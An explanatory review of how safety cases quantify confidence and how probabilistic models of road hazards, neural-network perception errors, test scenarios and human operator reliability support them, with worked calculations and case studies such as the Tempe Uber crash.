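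The reviewers also ask how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) illustrates this with a small model of software testing that uses invented numbers. Correct software passes the tests 98.5% of the time and incorrect software passes 33% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the software is correct by only about three. If the team first makes sure that the specification is testable, incorrect software passes only 13% of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds by more than seven.

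A safety case is finished when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call this standard indefeasibility and admit that it is very demanding. It is also hard to verify, because a team that stops finding doubts may be looking in the wrong places. Bloomfield and Rushby assign numerical confidence only to arguments that have passed the logical checks and the search for defeaters.

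Bloomfield and Rushby recommend developing probabilistic models outside the main safety case, so that specialists can review them and other cases can reuse them. The calculation also takes place outside the case, which uses the result as evidence. Popov describes the same arrangement for driverless cars. Models of the vehicle and its surroundings supply evidence to the safety case, alongside road data and simulations, and a separate assurance case justifies trust in the models.

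The six claims divide fairly neatly, with coverage, structure, parameters and computation in the model's own case and the risk limit and conditions of use in the main case. The danger is that the main case will use the model for something it wasn't validated for, so a reviewer who sees a "validated" model cited there has to check what the modellers validated it for. A model of robot crossings in a dry city could have an excellent case of its own and still be poor evidence about crossings in a wet city.

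### A risk of harm and a degree of belief

Two kinds of probability can appear in a safety case, and people often confuse them. The robot model gives the probability of a collision, which depends on roads, software and operators. A reviewer might also be 90% confident that the argument containing this model is sound, which is a judgment about claims, such as the claim that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first kind internal because it is part of the argument, and the second external because it assesses the argument from outside.

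Engineers can use a Bayesian network to model a system or to model confidence in the evidence about it, so the two uses are easy to confuse. A variable in the network can stand for "it is raining" or for "the evidence about rain is adequate". Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, describe a method by Wu and Kelly that uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability of certain events in a software architecture. Engineers then cite the result as evidence in the safety case. Graydon and Holloway left this method out of their criticism of belief calculations because its network models the system.

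A simple formula combines the two kinds. If *P* is the probability that the argument is correct, then

overall risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is not)

Suppose a model gives a rate of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour, a reviewer is 99% confident in the argument, and the rate would be 10⁻⁵ if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about 10⁻⁷ an hour, a hundred times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Lowering the model's figure to 10⁻¹² would make almost no difference. The chance that the argument is wrong would have to fall to 1 in 10,000 to add as little risk as the model's figure does. The weak point of the calculation is the 10⁻⁵, because it is the failure rate if the reviewer's best account of the system is wrong.

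### Calculating belief in an argument

In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) propose a way to calculate a probability, such as 99%, for a safety claim. They turn each claim in the argument into a true/false variable in a Bayesian network. A conclusion counts as true if and only if all its premises are true and the rule connecting them to it is sound. The result is a lower bound on the conclusion's probability, because a conclusion can be true even when one of the reasons for it is false.

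Their example is an argument that a system is acceptably safe because engineers have dealt with its two hazards. They assign a belief of 0.90 to what a review can show, 0.95 to testing, 0.99 to formal verification, and 0.99 to each of four supporting claims about tools and staff. Multiplying these gives 0.81. With 20 hazards the figure falls to 0.56, since each additional hazard lowers it by about 2%.

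In 2016, two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined twelve of the many similar methods that existed. They reproduced the published examples where they could and changed the inputs to see whether the answers stayed sensible. They found implausible results for nine methods. The other three lacked a suitable example to test, although later papers sometimes credit Graydon and Holloway with counterexamples to all twelve.

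One of the nine, by Ayoub and colleagues, scores how sufficient the support for a claim is. Graydon and Holloway gave it an argument with 21 hazards and replaced the good evidence about one of them with almost entirely inadequate evidence. The score for the top claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. They then merged 19 of the well-handled hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.079.

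Another method, by Zhao and colleagues, gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered that 85% to 0.1%, the method still gave 86.4% confidence in safety. It would therefore have given high confidence even to someone who almost completely distrusted the hazard list.

Graydon and Holloway also objected that nobody had a trustworthy source for the input numbers, and that few proposals explained how to use the output to make a decision. Without that explanation, a result of 80% could be ample or far too low. Only two of the twelve methods came with any empirical assessment: an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They concluded that there was no plausible justification for relying on these methods to decide whether to deploy a critical system.

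Nešić and colleagues designed their method partly as a reply to Graydon and Holloway. When the evidence for one hazard out of 20 is removed, belief in safety drops from 0.56 to 0.057, the kind of change Graydon and Holloway wanted. But Nešić and colleagues chose some of the inputs so that the original example would come out near 0.8, as in the earlier work. Their tests therefore show that the result changes in sensible directions, but not whether 0.81 was a reasonable starting value.

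Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the older methods were meant to check whether an argument is sound and measure its strength at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers would reject an argument with a hopeless hazard analysis before calculating its strength. Their formula also gives more sensible results in Zhao's example, because it multiplies by confidence in the side-claim that the hazard list is complete. With 90% confidence in the rest of the argument, it gives 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

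This reply relies heavily on the reviewers' judgment. For an argument divided by hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby take a weighted average of the confidence in each part. If confidence is 95% for 19 hazards and 5% for one, equal weights give an average of 90.5%, so the weak part lowers the result by only 4.5 points. They acknowledge that their calculation is not very sensitive to one bad claim among many, and rely on the earlier logical check to catch it. That check should catch a claim at 5%, but it is less clear what happens at 70%, where one reviewer might accept the claim as true and another might not.

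The choice of formula can affect the result more than the inputs do. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with three supporting claims, held with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. If the claims are independent and the conclusion requires all three, confidence in the conclusion is 0.61. If they are independent lines of evidence for the same conclusion, it is 0.997. Someone has to judge which description fits, because the calculation doesn't determine this.

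*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to general-purpose AI. One claim it assesses is that a developer would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. To do this, the developer has to detect a new kind of cyberattack, update its safety case and take the system offline. The paper puts confidence in these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Each step depends on the one before it, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the figures and get 22%. Even if every input is somewhat off, the result shows that the plan is weak and that detection is the first thing to improve.

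That is close to the role Bloomfield and Rushby now propose for these numbers. They recommend using them to compare arguments, find weak spots and decide where more evidence is worth gathering, with logic and defeaters as the main test. Any more ambitious use must still meet Graydon and Holloway's demand for evidence. They suggested checking whether different analysts get similar answers from the same argument, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. Neither reply includes such a study.

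### How much should frontier AI borrow?

Most of these methods come from the aircraft, nuclear and car industries. In 2026 researchers still disagreed about how much of this tradition suits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that start at release, and want developers to borrow much more of the tradition. They argue that a safety case should rest on a risk assessment in which engineers identify hazards, control them, set an acceptable level of risk and keep monitoring. Without that work, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision somebody has already made.

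Feakins and colleagues direct their objection partly at an influential framework by Clymer and colleagues. They also disagree with Hilton and colleagues, whom they read as treating an organisation's safety culture as relevant only to low-capability systems. They think that culture may matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand. Greenblatt doubts the whole safety case approach. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

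Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, are more doubtful about the older methods and conclude that these need significant adaptation. Classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can specify most of the ways a system might fail before it does. That assumption is fair for a reactor but poor for a language model, because people use it for almost anything and it can fail in ways that hide its own errors. European rules already call for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is.

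These positions are more compatible than they look. Feakins and colleagues mainly ask for a process, while Jackson and colleagues mainly doubt the numbers it would produce. A developer can search for hazards from the start of training and act on what it finds without believing it can add up the total risk.

It also helps to treat a risk model as a source of evidence for the safety case rather than a substitute for it, as Popov does and as Bloomfield and Rushby do. Suppose a developer's model gives a low expected loss from AI-assisted cyberattacks. The developer still has to argue that the model includes the attacks that matter, that the loss is acceptable to the people who would bear it, and that customers will use the system in the ways the model assumes. For a general-purpose system, the first is the hardest to argue, because nobody yet knows how to bound the attacks that the modellers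 left out.

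## Models of road hazards, perception failures and test scenarios for autonomous systems

The list of hazards is much easier to bound for a car on a motorway than for a chatbot. Most of the danger comes from other vehicles, and researchers have many recordings of how those behave. A team from Intel Labs and what is now City St George's, University of London, used such recordings to build two models of a driverless car. The models work much like the delivery-robot program but also represent the passage of time.

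### A motorway model

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that is always in one of six states: normal driving, hazard detected at once, hazard overlooked, hazard detected late, false alarm or accident. The car starts in normal driving. When a hazard occurs, such as a vehicle braking ahead, the car either detects it at once or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard can go away by itself, cause an accident or be detected late. After detecting a hazard, on time or late, the car either returns to normal driving or has an accident, which ends the run.

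The model needs the average time the car spends in each state and the probability of each possible next state. These numbers have very different origins:

| Parameter | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between hazards | 18 seconds | highD recordings |
| Average length of a hazard detected on time | 4.2 seconds | highD recordings |
| Average time in a hazard after late detection | 3.6 seconds | Assumed to be a little shorter |
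| Average time for which the car overlooks a hazard | 0.8, 1.6 or 3.2 seconds | Range based on Lyft data |
| Chance of overlooking a hazard | 0 to 5 in 10,000 | Varied |
| Chance of an accident during the oversight | 1 to 5 in 100,000 | Varied |
| Chance of an accident after late detection | 1 or 2 in 10,000 | Varied |
| Chance of an accident after correct detection | 0 to 2 in a million | Varied |

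Popov and colleagues looked for hazards in the highD dataset, which consists of drone recordings of human drivers on German motorways. They used only the traffic moving at 100 to 130 km/h and counted a hazard whenever two vehicles could collide within five seconds if the front one braked or the rear one sped up moderately. They found more than 16,000 hazards and assumed that a driverless car would meet the same hazards as a human driver.

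For perception, they trained an object detector on part of a public dataset from Lyft and used the rest to measure how long it lost sight of objects. Because no suitable data existed for the accident probabilities, they did a sensitivity analysis, varying the assumptions to see how much the result changed.

The result is the probability of a severe accident within 9,100 hours, which is just over a year of non-stop driving, or about a million kilometres. In the first of the six cases Popov and colleagues tried, the car always responds perfectly to hazards it detects on time. The probability of an accident is then almost 2% if the car overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000, and 8% if it overlooks 5 in 10,000.

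A reader can check the accident probability by hand. A hazard appears about every 22 seconds, so the car meets roughly 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours. It overlooks about 150 of them, and each overlooked hazard has about a 1.1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, which gives a total probability of 1.6%. Popov and colleagues also report that overlooking 1 in 1,000 hazards would raise this probability above 30%. The hand calculation gives 15%, and reaches 30% only if the other accident probabilities are at the top of their ranges.

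Three of the other cases made little difference:

- Changing how long the car overlooks a hazard had no visible effect, even with delays ten times longer.
- Raising the chance of an accident during the oversight from 1 to 5 in 100,000 took the result from just under 3% to 3.5%.
- False alarms barely mattered, even at a rate of 1%.

In the fourth case, the car can have an accident even after detecting a hazard correctly, because its safety monitors, the backup mechanisms meant to stop it from doing something dangerous, can fail. If they fail on one detected hazard in a million, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours is over 80%. At two in a million it is almost 100%. The last case added false alarms to these failures, which changed the results very little.

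### What the ranking depends on

The finding about delays follows from how the team built the model. Popov listed it among the less obvious results in his 2026 keynote. In the model, an overlooked hazard has the same chance of ending in an accident whether the car overlooks it for one second or thirty. A longer delay therefore can't make the car less safe in the model, although it could on a road. Someone who read only the results might conclude that developers needn't worry about slow detection.

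The dominance of failures after correct detection also needs a closer look. If the car overlooks a fraction *m* of hazards, and the chance of an accident is *c* after correct detection and *l* after an oversight, then

risk per hazard = (1 − *m*) × *c* + *m* × *l*

With *m* at 1 in 10,000 and *l* at 1.1 in 10,000, oversights contribute about 1 in 100 million. Failures after correct detection dominate, because *c*, at 1 in a million, is roughly ninety times larger. However, Popov and colleagues cite a measured miss rate of about 1 in 100 for real perception systems and chose much lower values for the model. At the measured rate, oversights would contribute 1.1 in a million, slightly more than failures after correct detection, so the ranking depends on how optimistic the modellers were about perception.

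It is also unclear whether the car in the first case is safe enough. Popov and colleagues take the human standard to be one severe accident per 100,000 hours. That is about a 9% chance of an accident over 9,100 hours, so both the 2% and the 8% results pass. Yet they describe safety at the 2% level as modest, because people drive hundreds of millions of kilometres between deaths and several million between injuries. A 2% chance per million kilometres is one accident every 50 million kilometres, which is worse than the human record if every accident kills someone and better if accidents only cause injuries. The model has a single accident state that doesn't separate deaths from injuries, so it can't be used to decide which comparison is right.

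### Exponential waiting times

In the motorway model, every waiting time has an exponential distribution, so a hazard that has already lasted ten seconds is no more likely to end in the next second than one that has just begun. Popov and colleagues admit that the recordings don't fit the exponential distribution well and that a formal test would reject it. They made this "convenience assumption", as Popov calls it, because it lets their software compute the answer in seconds, whereas simulating other distributions accurately could take days.

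It probably does little harm here. Popov points to a result that Littlewood published in 1975. When accidents are rare compared with moves between states, the time to the first accident is close to exponential whatever the shape of the individual waiting times. Its rate is

λ = Σ λᵢ P(*Sᵢ*)

where P(*Sᵢ*) is the share of time spent in state *i* and λᵢ is the accident rate in that state. The hand calculation above used only averages and came close to the published figures for the same reason.

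The shape of the exponential curve would matter if long hazards were disproportionately dangerous, but in the model every hazard has the same chance of causing an accident, however long it is. A reviewer with limited time should question that assumption before questioning the curve, even though the curve fits the data badly, as the modellers acknowledge.

### Adding junctions

A second model distinguishes between kinds of road and kinds of accident. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) describes the car with eight states, defined by three yes/no facts: whether it is at a junction, whether it is going faster than 54 km/h, and whether it is braking. Braking stands in for a hazard, so accidents can happen only in the four braking states. They are serious if the car is going faster than 54 km/h and minor otherwise.

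The car can move from each state to any of the other seven, so there are 56 transitions. The team estimated their rates from proprietary recordings of human drivers. Seven transitions never occurred in the data, and four occurred between one and four times.

The results resemble those of the first model. If the car initially misses 1 in 1,000 hazards but always responds perfectly to those it detects on time, the probability over 9,100 hours is 0.1% for a serious accident and 0.12% for a minor one. If its perception is perfect but its driving software fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ after timely detection, the probabilities are 1.2% and about 2%.

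This result can't be compared directly with the motorway model's, although it looks far better, because the junction figure is a failure rate per hour and the motorway figure is a probability of failure per hazard. In the motorway model, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ made an accident likely. With each hazard lasting 4.2 seconds, that probability is equivalent to about 9 failures per 10,000 hours of hazard, or 86 times the junction model's rate.

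In the last set of experiments, Popov and colleagues let perception and driving software fail together. The rate of failure after timely detection again determined the outcome, which they take as an example of defence in depth, because the car has to fail twice on the same hazard. But this result was predictable from the inputs. Late detection made the driving software 1,000 times likelier to fail only where the car detected 1 hazard in 100,000 late, and at most 100 times likelier where it detected 1 in 10,000 late, so late detections add no more than about 1% to the risk.

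### Checking the published rates

Popov and colleagues published the count and rate of each transition, so readers can check how they derived the rates from the counts. The recordings contain 3,111 exits from the state in which a car is going fast through a junction without braking. In 2,599 of them, the car left the junction, still fast and not braking. In only two, it started braking while still fast and inside the junction. Yet the published rate is 948 an hour for the common transition and 1,800 an hour for the rare one.

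These figures look like the inverse of the average wait before each transition, which doesn't reflect how often the transition happens. The cars spent about 3.4 hours in this state altogether, so two events amount to 0.6 an hour, one three-thousandth of the published rate. If the seven transitions compete at the published rates, as the paper's appendix suggests, the model makes a quarter of these cars brake hard inside the junction, whereas fewer than one in a thousand did in the recordings. Popov and colleagues acknowledge the large differences in counts and write that they "initially ignored" them.

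This could affect their advice to developers about where better perception would help most. For slow driving, they rank junctions ahead of the open road. But cars in the recordings entered the slow braking state about 3,000 times on the open road and fewer than 600 times at junctions. These counts support the opposite ranking unless a missed hazard at a junction is at least five times as dangerous in the model as one on the open road.

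Popov (2024) released the model files with *AV IntersectionModels*, so a reviewer can correct the rates and see whether the ranking changes. But the recordings are private, so an outsider cannot check the counts.

Popov and colleagues think such models are most useful early in design, when engineers have to decide how reliable each part of the car must be. Once a fleet has driven far enough to establish its accident rate, they write, the model would give a wider range of uncertainty than a direct estimate from the same data. They are confident that their software could solve models with tens of thousands of states, but finding data for all those states would be the main difficulty.

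### Estimating how often a neural network is wrong

Both hazard models reduce perception to a few numbers, mainly the chance of missing a hazard. For a neural network, that chance depends on what it is looking at. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a way to calculate it. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and estimate

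λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i* and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The first factor is the operational profile, and the second measures how robust the network is to small changes in its input.

In the simplest demonstration, a network sorts points on a square into two classes, and the square is divided into 62,500 cells. Counting every cell equally gives an error rate of 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it raises the rate to 0.49%, because inputs are most common near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes.

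To find λᵢ, Dong and colleagues run the network on random points from the cell and count the wrong outputs, so they need to know the correct output for each cell. If the cell contains labelled data, they use that label. If it is empty, they treat the network's most frequent output in that cell as correct. A region with no data where the network is consistently wrong therefore appears to have no errors. Treating the most frequent output as correct is one of seven assumptions they list, and they concede that it is a strong one if such regions exist.

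That may partly explain why the same network was wrong 1.8% of the time on ordinary test data, almost four times the calculated 0.49%. They attribute the difference to the network's robustness. But they also assume that their data follow the operational profile, in which case both figures should estimate the same quantity.

The published upper bound at 97.5% confidence is also suspiciously close to the central estimate (0.4899% versus 0.4891%). The paper's formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, but the published bound matches adding 1.96 times the listed variance itself. If the listed values are variances, the bound should be about 0.88%, but if they are standard deviations, the published bound was calculated correctly. Either way, the bound covers only uncertainty within the method's assumptions, not the possibility that those assumptions are wrong.

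Images have too many possible values to divide into cells like this. Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test a random sample of cells. They tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six kinds of object, including pipes and oil barrels, and on a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs.

In both cases they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered to fool it. Adversarial training made the underwater vehicle's network more reliable. On the ground vehicle, it cut average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the reliability estimate showed that the network could end up worse overall. A developer who measured only resistance to altered images would have missed this.

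The resulting probability can go into a larger model. In the underwater vehicle's fault tree, misclassification is a basic event that can give the path planner bad data, which can bring the vehicle too close to a pipeline. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the risk limit on how well human divers do the same job, but warn that there may not be enough records of divers' performance.

### Closing the loop

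A vehicle that steers by camera estimates its position repeatedly, and each estimate affects where it goes next, so an error might cancel out or build up. A fault tree doesn't capture this because it represents a misclassification as a single event.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet looks at a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The network is too complex to analyse directly along with the camera and the weather. The researchers therefore replaced it with a table of how often it is right, which they measured on 11,108 labelled images. For heading, which they divided into three classes, the table is:

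| True class | Network estimates 0 | Network estimates 1 | Network estimates 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The rest of the model is a loop in which the program draws an estimate from the row for the aircraft's true heading, the controller steers according to that estimate, and the aircraft moves. A probabilistic model checker, which accounts for every possible path instead of sampling some, then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

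This makes an unreadable component partly auditable. Nobody can tell what TaxiNet will do by inspecting its weights, but anyone can read the table and ask about the images behind it. For example, the 0% in the second row makes that error impossible in the model, but it comes from 2,101 images, which are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues address this with software that uses the counts to compute a confidence interval for the final probability.

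A confidence interval doesn't correct for the assumption that the images are independent draws from fixed conditions. In the model, for a given aircraft position, an error on one image doesn't make an error on the next more likely. On a real taxiway, if it is too dark to read one image correctly, it will probably still be too dark a moment later.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that TaxiNet gets the heading right on 91.25% of images in bright light but only 53.87% in the dark. Suppose that half of all trips are in the dark and that three wrong estimates in a row would put the aircraft in danger. A table that pools all the images has an error rate of 27.4%, so the chance that any given three estimates are all wrong is 2.1%. With separate tables for bright light and darkness, that chance is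 0.07% in bright light and 9.8% in the dark, or 4.9% on average. Pooling therefore understates the danger by more than half, for the same reason that leaving out the rain did for the delivery robot.

Watson and colleagues therefore make one table for each condition and analyse the conditions in sequence. The chance of an error over a bright stretch followed by a dark one is the chance of an error in the first, plus the chance of getting through the first without an error and then failing in the second. They can also leave the order of conditions open, without giving it a probability (this is called nondeterminism), and calculate a limit on the risk that holds for every order. The modeller then does not have to guess how often the light will change, but someone still has to decide which conditions need their own table.

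The same question arises for a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues add. It rejects images on which the network is more likely to be wrong, and the aircraft then takes another image. In tests, 82.1% of images passed. The model gives every new image the same 82.1% chance of passing, so three rejections in a row should happen about 6 times in 1,000. If the problem is fog or dirt on the lens, the second and third images will probably fail too, and the aircraft will have to stop or call for help much more often than the model predicts.

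### Writing test scenes as programs

The models so far deal in classes of situation, such as a junction or a dark taxiway. To test a vehicle in a simulator, an engineer needs a particular situation, with a van of a certain size parked at a certain distance. Scenic, a probabilistic programming language that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed, is designed for writing these. A Scenic program describes a scene but leaves some of the details random, so that each run produces a different concrete scene. In simplified form, a program for testing the campus shuttle could be:

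```
van   = parked van at the kerb, Uniform(10, 30) m ahead of the shuttle
child = pedestrian standing behind the van
speed = draw Uniform(1, 3)     # how fast the child walks, m/s
gap   = draw Uniform(8, 20)    # shuttle's distance when the child steps out, m
require the shuttle cannot see the child at the start
```

Like `condition` in the earlier programs, the last line discards any scene that breaks the rule. An engineer can generate thousands of variations from these few lines, and a reviewer can see what they all share more easily by reading the code than by watching the simulations.

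A distribution in a risk model is a claim about the world, but in a test program it may serve only to vary the scenes. Nobody has measured how far away shuttles are when children step out from behind vans, and the engineer may have picked 8 to 20 metres because a collision is almost impossible to avoid at shorter distances and easy to avoid at longer ones. A shuttle that hits the child in 3% of the generated scenes would therefore not necessarily hit 3% of children in real life.

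Test programs can still reveal faults to fix. But to estimate risk from them, the engineer has to know how often each kind of scene occurs on the campus and weight the results accordingly, as in importance sampling.

Popov has broader objections to scenario-based testing. He has found no justification for its advocates' assumption that a vehicle that handles difficult scenarios will also handle easy ones, which would make testing the easy ones unnecessary. People choose the difficult scenarios on a best-effort basis and may overlook important ones. It is also unclear what a manufacturer can claim from the results, or with how much confidence, whereas statistical inference from miles driven is slow but comes with a stated confidence.

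### What a simulator has to show

Regulators already accept some simulated evidence. According to Popov, approval under EU Regulation 2022/1426 relies on scenarios from the regulator, and the manufacturer runs each one on a road, on a test track or in a simulator. The manufacturer must also compare the simulator's behaviour with real driving or track tests. The UN rules passed in June 2026 similarly require developers to show that their virtual tools are credible.

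Popov finds it unclear what this comparison should cover, or what a manufacturer should do about the faults it reveals. He worries most about the simulator missing accidents that would happen in reality.

An invented example shows why. Suppose engineers run 10,000 scenes in a simulator and the shuttle collides in 10 of them, or 0.1%. They then restage 30 scenes on a track, using dummies. Of the 10 that ended in a simulated collision, 6 end in a real one. Of 20 randomly chosen scenes that the simulator passed, 1 ends in a collision. The estimated real collision rate is then

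0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.05 ≈ 5%

which is fifty times the simulator's figure. Almost all of it comes from the single collision that the simulator missed. The 4 false alarms hardly matter.

Even if all 20 scenes that the simulator passed had also gone without a collision on the track, the real collision rate among passed scenes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show by this method that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the engineers would need about 3,000 track runs without a collision, which would leave little need for the simulator.

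One track run can confirm that a simulated failure is a real fault, but engineers can rely on a simulated success only if they can argue why the simulator would have shown a collision if one were going to happen. This argument is much stronger if, in all 20 scenes, the simulator matches the track not only on the pass but also on when the shuttle first detects the child, how hard it brakes and how far from the child it stops.

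Dong and colleagues ran all their underwater tests in simulation. They set three conditions for relying on it: the developers can justify its fidelity, it covers enough scenarios, and at least some real-world testing supports it. Popov would go further and include the simulator's rate of missed accidents in the calculation of risk, as the example does. He also thinks developers should combine simulation with track tests and road driving, but knows of no work on how to choose the mix.

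A simulator can also be credible for one part of a vehicle and useless for another. It might predict stopping distances accurately but render rain that affects a neural network very differently from real rain. The engineers could then keep the simulator for the brakes and use a table of perception errors measured on real images taken in rain. They would have to state in the safety case which evidence supports which part.

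## Representing human operators and other people

Every version of the delivery-robot program gives the operator a fixed chance of failing to step in, either 10% overall or separate figures for rain and dry weather. A fixed number describes a brake reasonably well but a person poorly, because how well someone watches depends on how much else they have to do, how much they trust the machine and how often they have had to step in lately.

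People detect fewer failures in automation that seldom fails, according to research cited in the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). This can cancel out an improvement to the software. Suppose the robot company halves its software's miss rate from 1% to 0.5%, but the operator has less reason to stay alert and now fails on 20% of misses instead of 10%. The collision risk stays at 2 in a million, but a program that still had 0.10 in its third line would calculate it as 1 in a million.

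### A fixed error rate, adjusted for conditions

Nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of human error for decades, a practice called human reliability analysis. SPAR-H is one widely used method, and *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) explains where its numbers come from.

The analyst starts with a base error rate, which is 1 in 100 for diagnosis (noticing something and working out what to do) and 1 in 1,000 for action (such as operating the right switch). The analyst then multiplies this by a number for each of eight conditions. For diagnosis, the multipliers are:

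| Condition | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.01 | 10 |
| Stress | 1 | 5 |
| Complexity | 0.1 | 5 |
| Experience and training | 0.5 | 10 |
| Written procedures | 0.5 | 50 |
| Controls and displays | 0.5 | 50 |
| Fitness for duty | 1 | 5 |
| Work processes | 0.8 | 2 |

If the person is unfit for duty or has too little time to do the task, the analyst sets the error probability to 1.

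For the robot's operator, noticing a vehicle that the software missed counts as diagnosis (0.01) with barely enough time (× 10), so the probability of failure is 0.10, the figure in the first robot program. Rain is harder to rate because the analyst has to choose a label for blurred video. "Moderately complex" raises the figure to 0.20, "highly complex" to 0.50, and "poor display" to 1. If the operator's failure rate in dry weather is 0.10, the rain program then gives about 0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 collisions a year. The company's limit is 0.5, so the robots pass only if the analyst chooses "moderately complex".

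Boring and Blackman trace most of the multipliers to a 1983 handbook of error rates for control-room tasks. Expert judgement filled the gaps and supplied most of the credit for good conditions. Some values changed a lot between versions of the method. Between 1995 and 2005, the multiplier for missing procedures rose from 10 to 50, and the one for poor teamwork in diagnosis fell from 10 to 2.

The estimates are least reliable for emergencies. Under extreme stress, the handbook puts the chance of a wrong diagnosis at 0.25, but SPAR-H gives 0.05. The handbook warns that there are few data, partly because it would be unethical to put people under that much stress. Boring and Blackman also concede that the conditions may not be independent and that their effects may not multiply.

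### Testing the predictions on reactor crews

In 2014 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published the lessons of an international study that compared the predictions of methods for estimating operator failures with how real crews performed. Fourteen crews of licensed operators dealt with faults in a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each task, without seeing the results.

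In one task, crews had to find and isolate a steam generator with a burst tube. All 14 crews succeeded, but only 7 did when the experimenters also made some of the radiation readings fail. The task was defined the same way both times, so a single error rate would have been badly wrong for one version.

The analysts' predictions for the same task varied widely between methods, and some were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Some analysts correctly identified what would make a task difficult but hardly adjusted their predictions. No method was consistently conservative, so the NRC warns against assuming that any of them gives a safe upper limit. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* puts the spread of the calculated and experimental results at "close to three digits", which apparently means a factor of nearly 1,000.

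The methods could also be too pessimistic. Analysts commonly assume that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. In one scenario, some crews started emergency cooling too late to stop the steam generators drying out, but they all started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. By then they had new information, which the analysts' formula did not include.

Testing 14 crews can show that a prediction for a hard task was too optimistic, since 7 failures in 14 attempts imply a true failure rate between 23% and 77%. But 14 crews are too few to confirm that a failure rate is low. No failures in 14 attempts is compatible with a rate as high as 19%, so the study could not check a base rate of 1 in 100, let alone 1 in 1,000.

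The NRC's most useful finding for an auditor is that anyone can follow SPAR-H's arithmetic from the chosen multipliers to the answer, but it is much harder to see why the analyst chose those multipliers. That depends on how well the analyst documented the choice.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it delayed emergency braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator in the driver's seat take over.

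The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB found from video that she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, looked up about 1 second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. This looks slightly low, because the investigators seem to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact. A car braking to a halt covers only half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed. Correcting for this gives about 2.7 to 4.3 seconds, which strengthens the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash.

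The operator in the Uber crash had a good chance of catching a mistake while she was looking at the road and almost no chance while she was looking at her phone, so a constant failure rate that averaged the two would not have described her in either state. Uber trained its operators on a closed course, where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, and they had to pass a written test and a driving test. This operator had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award the previous quarter. A failure rate measured on the training course would probably have been low, and it might have been accurate for a trainee who was expecting a dummy. But by the night of the crash, she had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode.

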